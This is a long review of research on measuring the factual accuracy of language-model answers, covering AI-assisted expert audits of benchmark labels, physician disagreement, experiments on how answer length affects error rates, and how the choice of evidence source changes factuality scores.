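Huang and colleagues then had the same specialists review the claims again, this time with an AI agent's verdicts and reasons shown beside their own. The specialists could keep or change their earlier verdicts, and they knew that the agent might be wrong. After three such audits, each with a stronger agent, accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9%. The paper calls this four rounds because it includes the unaided one.

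| Round | Evidence available to the specialist | Accuracy on hidden claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None from an AI agent | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents, using GPT-4.1 | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval, using GPT-4.1 | 85.3% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval, using GPT-5 | 90.9% |

In the first audit, the specialist's accuracy improved because switching to the agent's verdict corrected many more errors than it introduced. The specialist switched four times out of five when the agent was right and the specialist had been wrong, but only about one time in six when the reverse was true. The agent alone was right on about 73% of the hidden claims, so the specialist and agent together did better than either did separately.

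No group of specialists rechecked the claims without an agent's help, so some of the improvement might have come from taking a second look. But the specialists corrected none of the 11% of claims that both they and the first agent had got wrong, which counts against this explanation. They may have felt reassured by the agent's agreement, but it seems more likely that they needed new evidence to change their minds. The 90.9% from the last round describes specialists working with strong software, so it can't be used to estimate what specialists know.

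The audits produced a benchmark of 944 claims, of which 621 form the test set. The agent DeepFact-Eval, using GPT-4.1, matched 83.4% of the test labels. Older checkers, which compare a claim with short search snippets, matched at most 58.5%. Their errors often came from treating a failed search as a lack of support. DeepFact-Eval processes whole documents and generates follow-up questions about details. Its lead may be somewhat inflated because the specialists had revised the labels after reading its arguments.

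The project took more than 400 hours of expert time, and checking a single difficult claim could take hours. Adding reviewers did not necessarily help. In a pilot, Huang and colleagues found that even a small change of topic within language-model research slowed reviewers down and led to more mistakes. A second reviewer from a neighbouring topic often deferred to the first, so the two agreed more often without being right more often.

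### Rechecking ExpertQA's labels

Huang and colleagues also used DeepFact-Eval to recheck ExpertQA. They took 200 claims from four fields. The original specialists had rated half of these definitely correct and half definitely incorrect. The agent's verdict differed from the specialists' label on 90 of the 200 claims. The researchers judged that 14 of those 90 were not factual claims, such as a suggestion that the user narrow down the question. They gave 30 of the remaining 76 to new specialists, who could see neither the original label nor the agent's verdict. The new specialists agreed with the agent's verdict on 28 of the 30.

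In one case, the original specialist judged it definitely correct that an in-memory database sits entirely in memory and "does not persist data on disk". Many such databases save copies to disk, so the statement is too absolute. A busy professional might let such a simplification pass.

This result doesn't give an error rate for ExpertQA as a whole, because the sample contained a far higher share of "definitely incorrect" claims than the full dataset does, and the recheck covered only claims on which the agent and the label differed. The new specialists could also use language models while checking, which may have biased their verdicts towards the agent's. ExpertQA does not include the reasons for each label, so nobody can tell whether the original specialist knew something that the second one missed. Still, 28 out of 30 is a large majority, and *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) found a similar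 pattern. It reviewed disputed labels in a group of fact-checking datasets that included ExpertQA, and attributed 117 disputes to wrong labels and 68 to errors by the models.

### Errors that medical reviewers miss

Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, found a similar problem in medicine, using mostly answers without planted errors. They collected 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. For 140 of these, the chatbot had been told to insert a factual error. Twenty medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers reviewed each answer in sections, usually a paragraph or list item. Reviewers disagreed on 23% of the 1,741 sections in the main analysis, and everyone who reviewed a section agreed that it contained an error in only six cases.

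Cecil and Freedman then also asked GPT-5 to look for errors. They sent 834 sections to two new groups, general practitioners, who relied on their training, and fact-checkers, who had to look for published evidence. In nearly all of these sections, reviewers had disagreed with each other or with GPT-5. If the general practitioners' decisions are taken as correct, an individual reviewer had found only 21% of the errors. Medical professionals found 12%, students 22%, and AI researchers 37%.

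The groups reviewed different sections, and the students and AI researchers had to find at least one source for each answer, while the medical professionals could rely on memory. The comparison therefore doesn't show that AI researchers know more medicine. Looking something up may matter more than knowing the field, at least for small details. In 12% of their judgements, the general practitioners reported that they couldn't decide without further research.

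The instructions also made the first reviewers less likely to report errors and the general practitioners more likely to. The first reviewers read that many, if not most, sections would be accurate, and they did not have to check references. The general practitioners read that earlier reviewers had noticed problems, and they could count a false reference as a minor error. If they saw no error or were unsure, they read the earlier comments and judged the section again, assuming the comments were correct. About 20% of their judgements then changed to "error". The 12% figure therefore reflects a broader definition of error as well as missed mistakes. But not all the missed errors were trivial, since general practitioners identified errors serious enough to hinder a patient in 35% of their judgements before considering the comments.

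Cecil and Freedman repeated the exercise on part of MedExpert, a dataset in which specialists had marked errors in chatbot answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. GPT-5 flagged 65 sections in which the original specialists had marked no errors, and medical experts confirmed an error in 51 of them. Some of these errors were minor, such as a claim about the use of stirrups during amniocentesis (a test that samples the fluid around a fetus), but others could cause harm, such as a claim about how much bleeding is normal afterwards.

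Long answers make such errors easier to overlook. The reviewers had also rated each answer as a whole, and these ratings correlated only weakly with the share of faulty sections (−0.39). Of the answers that had three or more sections and received the highest accuracy rating, most contained an error in at least one section. A specialist who judges a long answer sound may be right about its general message but have missed an error such as a wrong dose.

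### When specialists disagree for good reason

Two people can disagree about whether an answer contains an error without either being wrong. When two general practitioners judged the same section in Cecil and Freedman's study, they agreed 81% of the time, and pairs of fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time. Carelessness or fatigue probably caused some of the disagreement, but the study couldn't separate these from real differences of opinion.

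Physicians often disagree when evaluating medical answers. In HealthBench, a large dataset, physicians decide whether a chatbot's response meets a particular criterion. According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), they disagreed on 22.5% of its cases. Many of the criteria concern what makes a good response, so this is not a rate of factual disagreement. The disagreement still limits how well any automatic judge can do, since a judge can't match two physicians who give opposite verdicts.

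Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Decide less, communicate more*, looked more closely at why clinicians disagree. They took health claims from Reddit and used software to retrieve ten summaries of randomised controlled trials for each claim. Five clinicians read the same summaries and judged whether they supported the claim. The group discussed disagreements and revised the instructions over three rounds, but agreement remained low. In the final round, their agreement on whether the evidence as a whole supported a claim had a kappa of 0.12, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

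That round covered only five claims, and the clinicians answered "no relevant abstracts" in 20 of the 25 judgements, often because a suitable trial was unlikely to exist. One claim was that grapefruit might affect two epilepsy drugs, and nobody had run a trial of that combination. Other trials would be unethical, such as one that assigned people to smoke. A checker that accepts only trial evidence would find no support for such claims even when doctors have other grounds for believing them.

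Even when relevant trials existed, clinicians could read them differently. A patient with lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissue, wrote that their doctor wanted to use the steroid prednisone to reduce kidney inflammation. One clinician concluded that the trials supported the claim, because most found that prednisone worked when combined with another drug. Another decided that they partly refuted it, because patients on prednisone alone seemed to get worse. A third found none of the trials relevant, because every patient took prednisone and only the additional drugs differed, which made it impossible to isolate prednisone's effect. Each reading is defensible, and the choice depends on whether the claim is about prednisone alone or the whole treatment.

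To reduce this ambiguity, Joseph and colleagues later specified the patients, treatment and outcome for each claim, but some ambiguity remained. One patient had heard that pineapple juice was good for sinus problems. If the patient meant that it would help within a few days, Joseph and colleagues treat the claim as false. Even then, one clinician might call it a small exaggeration because the juice may help slowly, while another might call it a harmful falsehood because it could delay better treatment. In discussion, the clinicians often accepted each other's explanations even when they had chosen different labels.

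These were informal claims by patients, and a chatbot's answers are usually more precise. But chatbots also answer patients who write this way, and many of ExpertQA's questions are hypothetical cases or requests for opinions. When only one specialist judges each claim, a dataset's users can't tell a mistaken label from one side of a reasonable disagreement. *AcuityBench* (2026), which tests how well models recognise the urgency of a medical problem, uses several physicians' judgements to make that distinction. It scores a model's accuracy on cases where the physicians agree, and measures how well the model's answers reflect the physicians' uncertainty on the rest.

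## Experiments on whether longer answers contain more errors

Comparing long answers with short ones doesn't show whether length causes errors, because harder questions may draw longer answers and stronger models may write more. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on legal research, the models that wrote longer answers tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. The paper attributes this to the models' ability rather than the length of their answers. GPT-5.5 had the second-highest accuracy even though its answers were among the shortest, at about 990 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 2,320. Much of the extra text was headings, background and undisputed legal points. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found the opposite pattern within a single model, Mistral, whose wrong answers tended to be longer than its right ones. A controlled experiment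 removes differences in model and question by changing only the requested length.

### The same subjects at five lengths

Zhao and colleagues ran this experiment with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They asked it for biographies of 183 people and for descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as Hendra virus, from 26 topics including music and chemistry. They added an instruction to write around 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. An automatic checker then looked for support for each atomic fact on Wikipedia and, if it found none, in Google results.

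Factual precision on the biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. On the other subjects it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

These averages understate how much less reliable the added text is. If facts are spread evenly, so that 500 words hold five times as many as 100, the precision of the extra 400 words in a biography is:

(5 × 90.5 − 94.5) / 4 = 89.5%

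The error rate in the added text is therefore 10.5%, against 5.5% in the short answers. For every 100 facts and 5.5 errors in the short biographies, the long ones contain 500 facts and 47.5 errors, which is more than eight times as many errors for five times as many facts. On the other subjects, the added text has an error rate of 3.4%, and the number of errors also rises about eightfold.

By the same calculation, the second hundred words of a biography are 89.9% correct and the remaining three hundred are 89.4% correct. Most of the drop therefore comes early, and the text added later is about equally reliable. The calculation is approximate because GPT-4o writes each answer afresh instead of adding 400 words to the short version. In a separate set of GPT-4o's biographies, precision fell similarly, from 97.1% in the first sentence to an average of 90.8% in the rest. Biographies usually open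 with well-documented facts, such as a person's occupation and date of birth, and these make up more of a short answer than of a long one.

The error rate rose by a factor of about 1.7 for biographies and 1.6 for the other subjects. If it rose by a similar factor in a field where short answers had a 20% error rate, 500-word answers would have an error rate of about a third. But two comparisons are too few to establish that the increase is similar across fields, and none of the questions came from specialists.

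### Whether one error leads to another

Zhao and colleagues used biographies to test three possible reasons why longer answers contain more errors. An early error might lead to later ones, the growing amount of text the model has to take into account might reduce its accuracy, or the model might run out of facts it knows well.

To test whether one error led to others, they marked each atomic fact as right or wrong, in order, and measured how well an error predicted errors one, two or more places later. For GPT-4o, the correlation between neighbouring facts was about 0.1, and at greater distances it was close to zero. GPT-3.5 gave a similar result, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, had a correlation of 0.18 between neighbours. Even these weak correlations might not come from one error causing another, because neighbouring facts often come from the same sentence and may share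 a mistaken premise.

The calculation compares each error with the average error rate of the same answer. Otherwise, a biography of an obscure person, with errors throughout, could look as if its early errors had caused the later ones. But an early mistake that made everything after it slightly worse would also raise the average, so the correlation could fail to show its effect.

The researchers therefore also made the first sentence of each biography false and had GPT-4o continue from both the original and the altered version. For example, they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth from July 13, 1942, to July 14, 1943.

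| Part of the biography | Precision after original opening | Precision after altered opening |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.1% | 83.0% |
| Second sentence | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| All sentences after the first | 90.8% | 91.2% |

The false opening barely affected the second sentence, and the rest was slightly more accurate. The altered version also had fewer facts after the first sentence, an average of 58.6 instead of 60.4, so the model may have left out some doubtful details.

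This is good evidence that a wrong detail at the start of a biography doesn't make the rest wrong, but it is weaker evidence about answers whose later parts depend on the opening. The altered first sentences were still 83% correct. A wrong birth date also has little bearing on which films an actor made, whereas a wrong diagnosis could make every later treatment recommendation wrong.

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) found that more errors in a model's earlier output made its later output less likely to be correct. The experiment used tasks with one correct output that a program can calculate, such as replacing each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner (A with T and C with G). The researchers changed letters that a model had already written, making some right ones wrong and some wrong ones right, and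 then had the model produce a later letter again. The accuracy of the whole earlier output had about twice the effect of the accuracy of the last ten letters, and adding errors lowered the later letter's accuracy more than fixing errors raised it.

The two results are compatible if errors spread more in some tasks than in others. In the DNA task, the earlier letters are examples of the rule the model has to follow, so wrong letters may obscure the rule. The facts in a biography are mostly independent of each other. Specialist answers probably include both kinds of text. A list of side effects is more like a biography, and a worked dosage calculation is more like the DNA task.

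*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) also reports that an error makes later errors more likely. In the experiment, 16 models answered questions with five parts, each requiring one fact. The models were correct 57% of the time after four correct answers, but only 24% of the time after three wrong ones. But the researchers chose half their topics from heavily read Wikipedia pages and half from little-read ones. Such a mixture would produce runs of right and wrong answers even if no answer affected the next, because a run of right answers usually means that the topic is easy.

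### Whether preceding text reduces accuracy

Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of preceding text by asking for biographies in two sections and scoring only the second, which was always about 200 words on the person's career. The first section covered either early life or personal life, and its requested length varied from 100 to 500 words.

The career section's precision hardly changed when the early-life section before it grew from 100 words to about 400, going from 92.50% to 92.26%. When the first topic was personal life instead, precision rose slightly, from 92.49% to 92.79%. Length alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the four-point fall in the main experiment.

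Every career section followed at least 100 words of other text, though, so the test could not detect an effect that had reached its full size by then. In the DNA task, Amit and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the output grew, even after they adjusted for earlier errors, and 95% of that loss occurred within about the first 67 letters. This shows that longer output can reduce accuracy when a task needs no stored facts that could run out, but letters and facts aren't comparable units, so the same may not happen in biographies. A 500-word section is also much shorter than the reports that research agents now write.

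### Running out of reliable facts

Zhao and colleagues favour the explanation that the model uses its best-known facts first and turns to less certain ones when it has to keep writing. They tested this by changing how much GPT-4o had to write on each topic while keeping the length of the answer the same. In one condition, it wrote about 400 words on a person's early life and, in a separate answer, about 400 words on their career. In the other, each 400-word answer gave about 200 words to each topic, and the researchers asked for the topics in both orders. Each condition therefore produced about 400 words per topic for each person.

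Answers that covered two topics were more accurate than single-topic answers for every pair tested, by 2.25 to 2.86 percentage points. Precision rose from 86.02% to 88.27% for early life and career, and from 82.49% to 85.35% for early life and personal life. The error rate fell by about 16% in both cases. If the first 200 words of the single-topic answers were as accurate as the two-topic answers, then the second 200 words were only about 84% correct for the early life and career pair.

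This is the best evidence for the explanation, because the total length stayed the same and only the amount requested on each topic changed. It doesn't show how much of the fall in the main experiment the explanation accounts for, since a request for 400 words on someone's early life is unusual and may require more information than anyone has recorded. The researchers also couldn't directly check which facts GPT-4o had learned.

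In *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation*, Tu, Meng and colleagues (2024) turned claims from biographies written by ChatGPT into questions with answers, such as "What nationality is Lanny Flaherty?" and "American", and asked ChatGPT whether each answer was right. When they added "None of the above" as an option, ChatGPT no longer marked many of the supported claims as right, and this happened more often with claims from later in the biography. This is some indirect evidence that the model was less confident about the later facts even when they were true.

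One of Zhao and colleagues' examples fits the explanation less well. GPT-4o's 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru wrongly dates his appointment as chief justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court to 2009, while its 100-word biography has him in that post from February 2010. The error in the longer answer therefore looks more like inconsistent recall than a lack of facts.

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues tested inconsistent recall directly by asking each model for the same 3,000 facts twice, once in separate questions and once in groups of five. The questions specified the facts, so the models could not fill space with details of their own choosing. Nearly all the models were still more accurate when they answered one question at a time. When a model gave a fact correctly only once, it was usually in response to the separate question. In those cases the model could produce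 the fact but failed to do so in the longer answer.

Accuracy in the grouped answers also fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. Question order may explain some of this drop, since the model that wrote the questions from Wikipedia articles may have put the easier ones first. The models tested were small, with between 1 and 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so they may have more trouble than larger models with several questions at once.

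Models can also add unsupported facts when they edit a text. *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026) had models rewrite doctors' messages to patients in a more empathetic tone. When the original was under 200 characters, the rewrite contained 1.45 to 1.90 times as many facts, depending on the model. When it was over 600 characters, the number of facts stayed about the same. For every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash, precision was 12 to 23 points lower on the short messages. The risk came from having little material to work with, but models don't have to respond by inventing details, since Gemini's precision stayed between 0.90 and 0.95.

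Fiction is a useful comparison because writing it doesn't depend on a supply of true facts that could run out. *Lost in Stories* (2026) counted contradictions in long stories by newer models and found that the number grew roughly linearly with length. That suggests a fairly steady error rate, unlike in the biographies, where errors rose eightfold when the text was five times as long. But contradictions in a story are a different kind of failure from factual errors in a biography, so the comparison is only suggestive.

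Finally, some of the facts counted as errors in longer biographies may be true. Zhao and colleagues counted a fact as an error if their checker found no support for it, and support is harder to find for obscure details. The checker agreed with human annotators on 89% of facts overall, but if it missed support for obscure details even slightly more often, that could explain part of a four-point fall.

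### Why earlier findings seemed to conflict

Earlier studies variously reported that errors became more frequent later in an answer, that longer answers were slightly less accurate, and that length made no difference. Differences in study design explain most of the disagreement.

Min and colleagues found more errors in the later parts of biographies. Tu and colleagues divided each biography from that study into fifths, reanalysed the human labels, and found that the share of unsupported claims rose towards the end. In automatic scoring, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus were also most accurate at the start of their answers. For two Mistral AI models, the share of supported claims stayed fairly steady, but the number of unsupported claims still rose because later parts of the answers contained more claims.

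Position within an answer and total length are different variables. A biography could become less accurate towards the end because biographies move from basic facts to minor ones, and a short biography might decline in the same way on a smaller scale.

*Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), a Google DeepMind paper, did vary the total length of answers. It introduced LongFact, a set of questions that call for long answers and cover 38 topics. According to an excerpt in *How AI Judges the Accuracy of Its Own Answers*, the researchers told GPT-4 Turbo to respond in 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 sentences, and precision was slightly lower for longer responses. This agrees with the later result from GPT-4o, but the experiment did not test possible causes.

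*Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2023) is the apparent exception. Zhao and colleagues cite it as finding that longer descriptions don't lead to more hallucinations. It is about models that describe images and sometimes mention objects that aren't there. Zhou, Cui and colleagues found that these invented objects were concentrated near the end of both long and short descriptions, and concluded that shortening descriptions doesn't remove the pattern. This finding is about where errors occur, so longer descriptions could still have a higher error rate. The short descriptions also came from different models, so the comparison did not isolate length.

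| Study | What varied | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues | Position within a biography | More unsupported claims later on |
| *Long-form factuality in large language models* | Requested number of sentences | Slightly lower precision in longer answers |
| Zhao and colleagues | Requested number of words | Lower precision in longer answers |
| Zhou and colleagues | Position within an image description | Invented objects concentrated near the end at any length |
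| Obaid ul Islam and colleagues | Facts requested singly or in groups of five | Lower accuracy in groups for nearly all models |

Even in a controlled experiment, asking a model for a certain length can change more than the length of its answer. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) tested models on LongFact questions with and without an instruction about length and structure. With the instruction and a limit of 256 tokens, the share of responses labelled as hallucinated fell from 83.6% to 12.3% in one instruction-tuned model and from 72.8% to 14.8% in another. In a base model, which does not follow such instructions, the share fell only from 92.9% to 90.4%. The instruction may have led the two tuned models to choose different facts. A difference in errors between requested lengths may therefore reflect both the length of the answers and other effects of the instruction.

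Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, have had less testing of this kind. The 16 models that Obaid ul Islam and colleagues tested included reasoning versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3. In nearly every model, separate and grouped answers were both right or both wrong for 73% to 78% of facts, so reasoning did not remove the inconsistency. Amit and colleagues compared models with and without reasoning on their calculated tasks and found that reasoning improved precision by a relative 78%, but made the models' confidence a worse guide to which parts were wrong. Testing whether reasoning also makes accuracy fall more slowly with length, rather than just raising it overall, would need a separate comparison.

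### When the model writes from sources

Tu and colleagues found that giving a model retrieved information made its answers more accurate overall. Accuracy still fell towards the end of the answers, even though a model that writes from supplied documents should be less affected by running out of facts it can recall.

Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, studied summaries of documents between about 1,000 and 8,000 tokens long. They divided each summary into five equal parts and used an entailment model to score how well the document supported each part. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote long summaries of the longest documents, the score fell from 0.76 in the first part to 0.61 in the last. The score fell less for documents of about 1,000 tokens, from 0.77 to 0.69, but those summaries were also shorter because they were limited to 30% of the document's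 length. When the researchers asked for only 100 to 200 words, the late decline was similar for short and long documents, so the length of the summary may matter more than the length of the source. Mistral 7B was an exception, as its scores usually stayed level or rose.

Yang and colleagues suggest that as a summary grows, the model attends more to its own earlier text and less to the document. Llama's attention had shifted this way by the final sentence, while Mistral's stayed about the same. A difference between two models is weak evidence for a cause, but one remedy the researchers tested is also relevant. Summarising the document in pieces and merging the results raised the score of the summary's last part from 0.64 to 0.75, almost closing the gap with the earlier parts.

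The scoring method may explain some of the decline. Like the automatic score in *RARR*, it keeps only the best match with a single piece of the source, so a closing sentence that combines several points could score poorly. Human-written summaries of news articles did not show the same fall at the end, which makes it less likely that summaries naturally end with poorly supported text. But people may write different kinds of endings than models do.

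Research agents face the added difficulty of combining many sources. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) varied the number of searches and other tool calls an agent made, from 2 to 150, and checked whether the cited claims were accurate. Accuracy fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4, which had already dropped to 46% by 10 calls. More than 92% of links still worked and led to relevant pages. The paper attributes the decline to information overload. The experiment varied the amount of searching rather than the length of the answer, so it can't separate their effects if agents that search more also write more. It does show that accuracy can fall sharply even when the model has plenty of relevant material.

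### What this means for attribution

The main length experiments measured factuality. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-4o's answers had no citations, and the checker accepted support from any page it found. The results therefore don't directly measure how often a citation in a long answer supports its claim.

The precision figures for biographies give a rough idea of how much false claims could lower attribution when a system writes first and looks for sources afterwards. Suppose the search finds a supporting source for 80% of true claims and for no false ones. Then 75.6% of claims would have support at 100 words and 72.4% at 500, so the extra errors would lower attribution by only about three percentage points.

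The fall could be much larger if sources for the added details were also harder to find. Suppose the search still finds sources for 80% of true claims in the first 100 words but for only 60% in the other 400. About 58% of the claims in the longer answer would then be supported, a fall of more than 17 points, mostly because the search found no source for some true claims. This pattern is plausible for specialist answers, since the narrow details that lengthen them often appear on only a few pages.

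When a model writes from retrieved documents, a longer answer could have higher factual precision but worse attribution if the model adds true statements from memory that the cited documents don't contain. To measure how length affects attribution, researchers would need to give a system the same documents at every requested length and check each claim against its citation.

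## Experiments that change the source answers are checked against

Researchers can also test what a factuality score measures by checking the same answers against a different evidence source. Any change in the score must then come from the checking.

### Wikipedia and the web

Before running their length experiments, Zhao and colleagues compared three automatic checkers on 786 atomic facts from 18 biographies. The checkers were *FActScore*, SAFE and a two-stage checker they built for the study. Three university students with full internet access judged each fact, and the majority verdict counted as correct. The students all agreed on 685 facts.

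| Checker | Evidence | Agreement with the students | Cost per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FActScore* | One Wikipedia page | 70.0% | $0.02 |
| SAFE | Google results, five searches per fact | 84.5% | $0.49 |
| Two-stage checker | One Wikipedia page, then one Google search if the page gives no support | 89.3% | $0.07 |

The single-page checker missed support that was on other pages. One biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty mentioned that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. This is on the film's Wikipedia page but not on Flaherty's, so the checker counted a true statement as an error.

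Google covers far more, but it returns short snippets with little context. SAFE rejected the claim that the Argentine actor Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays, although several paragraphs of his Wikipedia page support it. It also rejected the true claim that the film *City of God* received four Academy Award nominations. In the snippets, the film's total of 50 nominations appeared next to the words "Academy Awards", and all five searches returned much the same text.

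The three checkers also differ in other ways, such as whether they rewrite a fact like "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford" to name the film, so the 19-point gap between the first and third is not entirely due to the source. The students were also told to compare each fact with sources such as Wikipedia and Google results, which favours checkers that search the same places. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their checker may lack specialist knowledge found only in sources such as scientific journals, so the 89% may not carry over to a question about drug interactions.

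In a cleaner test, part of their comparison of training methods, Amatya and colleagues checked the same biography claims twice with the same verifier, first against ten web search results per claim and then against passages from the subject's article in a 2023 copy of Wikipedia. For the untrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, the average number of supported claims per biography fell from 12.0 to 5.5, and precision fell from 35% to 14%. Precision fell by about twenty percentage points for all the models that wrote long answers. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that had web support, while nearly all the claims with Wikipedia support also had web support.

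The ranking of the models also depended on the source. Two of the trained models had slightly lower precision than the untrained one when their biographies were checked against the web, but higher precision when the same biographies were checked against Wikipedia. The difference on Wikipedia was statistically significant for one of them. A developer choosing between these models could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on the source.

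Some of the claims that lost support were true but off topic. When asked for a biography of Rangi Te Kanawa, one trained model gave facts about the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa instead. A web search can confirm those facts, but an article about Rangi would have little reason to include them. Switching to the subject's own article therefore also made the test stricter about relevance.

Two members of the team audited a sample of verdicts against the evidence that the search had returned, without seeing the automatic labels. The results cover only claims on which they agreed with each other. With web evidence, they confirmed 97% of the "supported" verdicts but only 65% of the "unsupported" ones, so the web-based precision is probably too low. With Wikipedia evidence, they confirmed 76% of the "supported" verdicts and 78% of the "unsupported" ones. The Wikipedia figures come from only 142 claims,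 but they suggest that the verifier made mistakes in both directions and that gaps in Wikipedia did not cause all of the lost support.

### Specialist collections

*Comparing Knowledge Sources for Open-Domain Scientific Claim Verification* (Vladika and Matthes, 2024) compares Wikipedia with PubMed, a database of biomedical research papers, as sources for checking medical claims. It uses four sets of claims. SciFact and PubMedQA contain claims drawn from biomedical papers, HealthFC covers everyday health questions, and CoVert consists of health claims from Twitter. For each claim, the system retrieved ten documents, picked the ten most relevant sentences and used an entailment model to decide whether they supported or refuted the claim. A further test used ten Google snippets as evidence.

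The table gives F1 scores for the "supported" label, which combine the share of true claims the system accepted with the share of accepted claims that were true. The PubMed and Wikipedia columns use a search that matches meaning rather than exact words. The last column gives the score a system would get by answering "supported" every time, calculated from the share of true claims in each set.

| Claims | PubMed | Wikipedia | Google snippets | Evidence supplied with the dataset | Always "supported" |
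|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 76.8 | 75.4 | 82.7 | 82.8 | 79.4 |
| PubMedQA | 74.5 | 73.2 | 78.5 | 77.3 | 76.6 |
| HealthFC | 72.0 | 76.5 | 74.5 | 81.9 | 76.4 |
| CoVert | 76.2 | 82.5 | 72.3 | 83.4 | 85.7 |

Vladika and Matthes conclude that PubMed works better for specialist claims and Wikipedia for everyday ones. The scores tend to support this, but they are weak evidence, because answering "supported" every time would have matched or beaten nearly all the results from PubMed and Wikipedia. Some scores also go against the conclusion. With a keyword search, PubMed had a higher F1 than Wikipedia on CoVert and a lower one on PubMedQA. Google's high scores on the two research datasets are also weak evidence. Vladika and Matthes call them an artefact, and the precision and recall on PubMedQA imply that the system accepted about 89% of the claims, when only 62% were true.

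Two false claims in HealthFC show how evidence from PubMed and Wikipedia can differ. The first is that regular vitamin C prevents colds. The PubMed search found a paper reporting that vitamin C affects the length and severity of colds, and the system accepted the claim. Wikipedia's article cites a review that addresses prevention directly, and with that evidence the system rejected the claim. The second is that ginkgo extract relieves tinnitus. PubMed supplied a 1998 abstract describing ginkgo as a treatment for tinnitus, while Wikipedia supplied a summary of systematic reviews that found no evidence of a benefit. A research database holds many individual papers, including old ones that later work has superseded, and a system that reads only a few sentences may not detect this. An encyclopedia article often already reflects some weighing of the evidence.

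PubMed had a much clearer advantage over Wikipedia in a later study. *Contradiction to Consensus* (Biswas and Uzuner, 2026) tested five language models on the same claims with evidence from Wikipedia, PubMed, Google or all three. On SciFact, accuracy was 39–45% with Wikipedia and 57–60% with PubMed, a gain of 15 to 18 points for every model. Google did about as well as PubMed, at 55–59%. SciFact's claims come from research papers in PubMed, which gave PubMed an advantage it would not have when checking a chatbot's answers.

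The advantage disappeared on PubHealth, a set of public health claims, where accuracy was 18–44% with PubMed and 47–56% with Google. Research papers don't discuss every kind of health claim.

Merging evidence from every source did not reliably improve accuracy either. On a set of controversial social and political claims, it raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 405B from 44% with Google alone to 57%. But on LIAR, a set of political claims, it lowered accuracy by 9 to 12 points for all five models. Irrelevant passages probably caused the drop, since PubMed contains little about politicians' statements.

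*The Choice of Knowledge Base in Automated Claim Checking* (2021) similarly found that accuracy depended on the source with older models. Wikipedia gave slightly better accuracy than Google on one set of claims (74% against 72%) and much worse accuracy on another (38% against 61%). The paper proposes choosing a source automatically for each set, which would help when one source suits most of the claims. A long medical answer may need several sources, since one sentence may repeat common advice and the next may cite a drug trial.

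### Claims taken from medical answers

Most of the claims in these datasets were written or selected for checking, but a chatbot's answer first has to be split into claims. Medical advice is harder to split than a biography. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence advising that a patient may need a specialist "if the tests are rare or uncommon". The *FActScore* method turned this into the claim "The tests are rare", which the answer never made. In a sample of three answers, reviewers judged 14 of that method's 75 claims valid, compared with 28 of 39 from a method designed to keep such conditions.

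*MedScore* also varied the source. The answers were doctors' replies to 300 questions on Reddit, rewritten by a language model to explain terms and add sympathy without changing the advice. The checkers used a model's own knowledge, the doctor's original reply or a collection of medical texts, and the scores varied significantly with the source. The scores measure different things, since a correct explanation that the model added may have support in a textbook but none in the doctor's reply.

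In a larger study, *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether this kind of checking finds the errors that clinicians find. They used MedExpert, the dataset of answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health that Cecil and Freedman partly rechecked. According to *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), practising clinicians wrote its 108 questions and five models answered each one, for a total of 540 question-answer pairs.

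The answers contained 27,751 claims. For each one, a search returned ten passages from a collection of 30.3 million, taken from PubMed, medical textbooks and StatPearls, a medical reference work. The researchers left out Wikipedia because searches sometimes returned dialogue or plot details from medical dramas. A language model then labelled the claim "supported", "refuted", "no evidence" or, if the passages conflicted, "ambiguous". In the main results, the system reports an error in a sentence only if it labels at least one of the sentence's claims "refuted".

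Five clinicians rechecked 225 sentences that clinicians had originally marked as containing factual errors, and kept only 86. They judged that many of the others had no error, left something out, or had received only a general comment. This is further evidence that one specialist's verdict can be unreliable. The five could see the automatic verdicts and reasoning, which may have influenced them, but any influence would probably have raised the system's measured success.

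Huang, Dai and colleagues used the 225 rechecked sentences for most of their tests. The best of four search methods, combined with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, found 22 of the 86 errors, or 25.6%. With so few errors, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 17.5% to 35.7%.

In 38 of the 86 faulty sentences, the system labelled every claim "supported", accepting statements that the clinicians considered wrong. This would make the answers' factual precision look too high. Evidence that is only loosely related to a claim can cause this kind of error, whereas missing evidence can make a good answer look bad.

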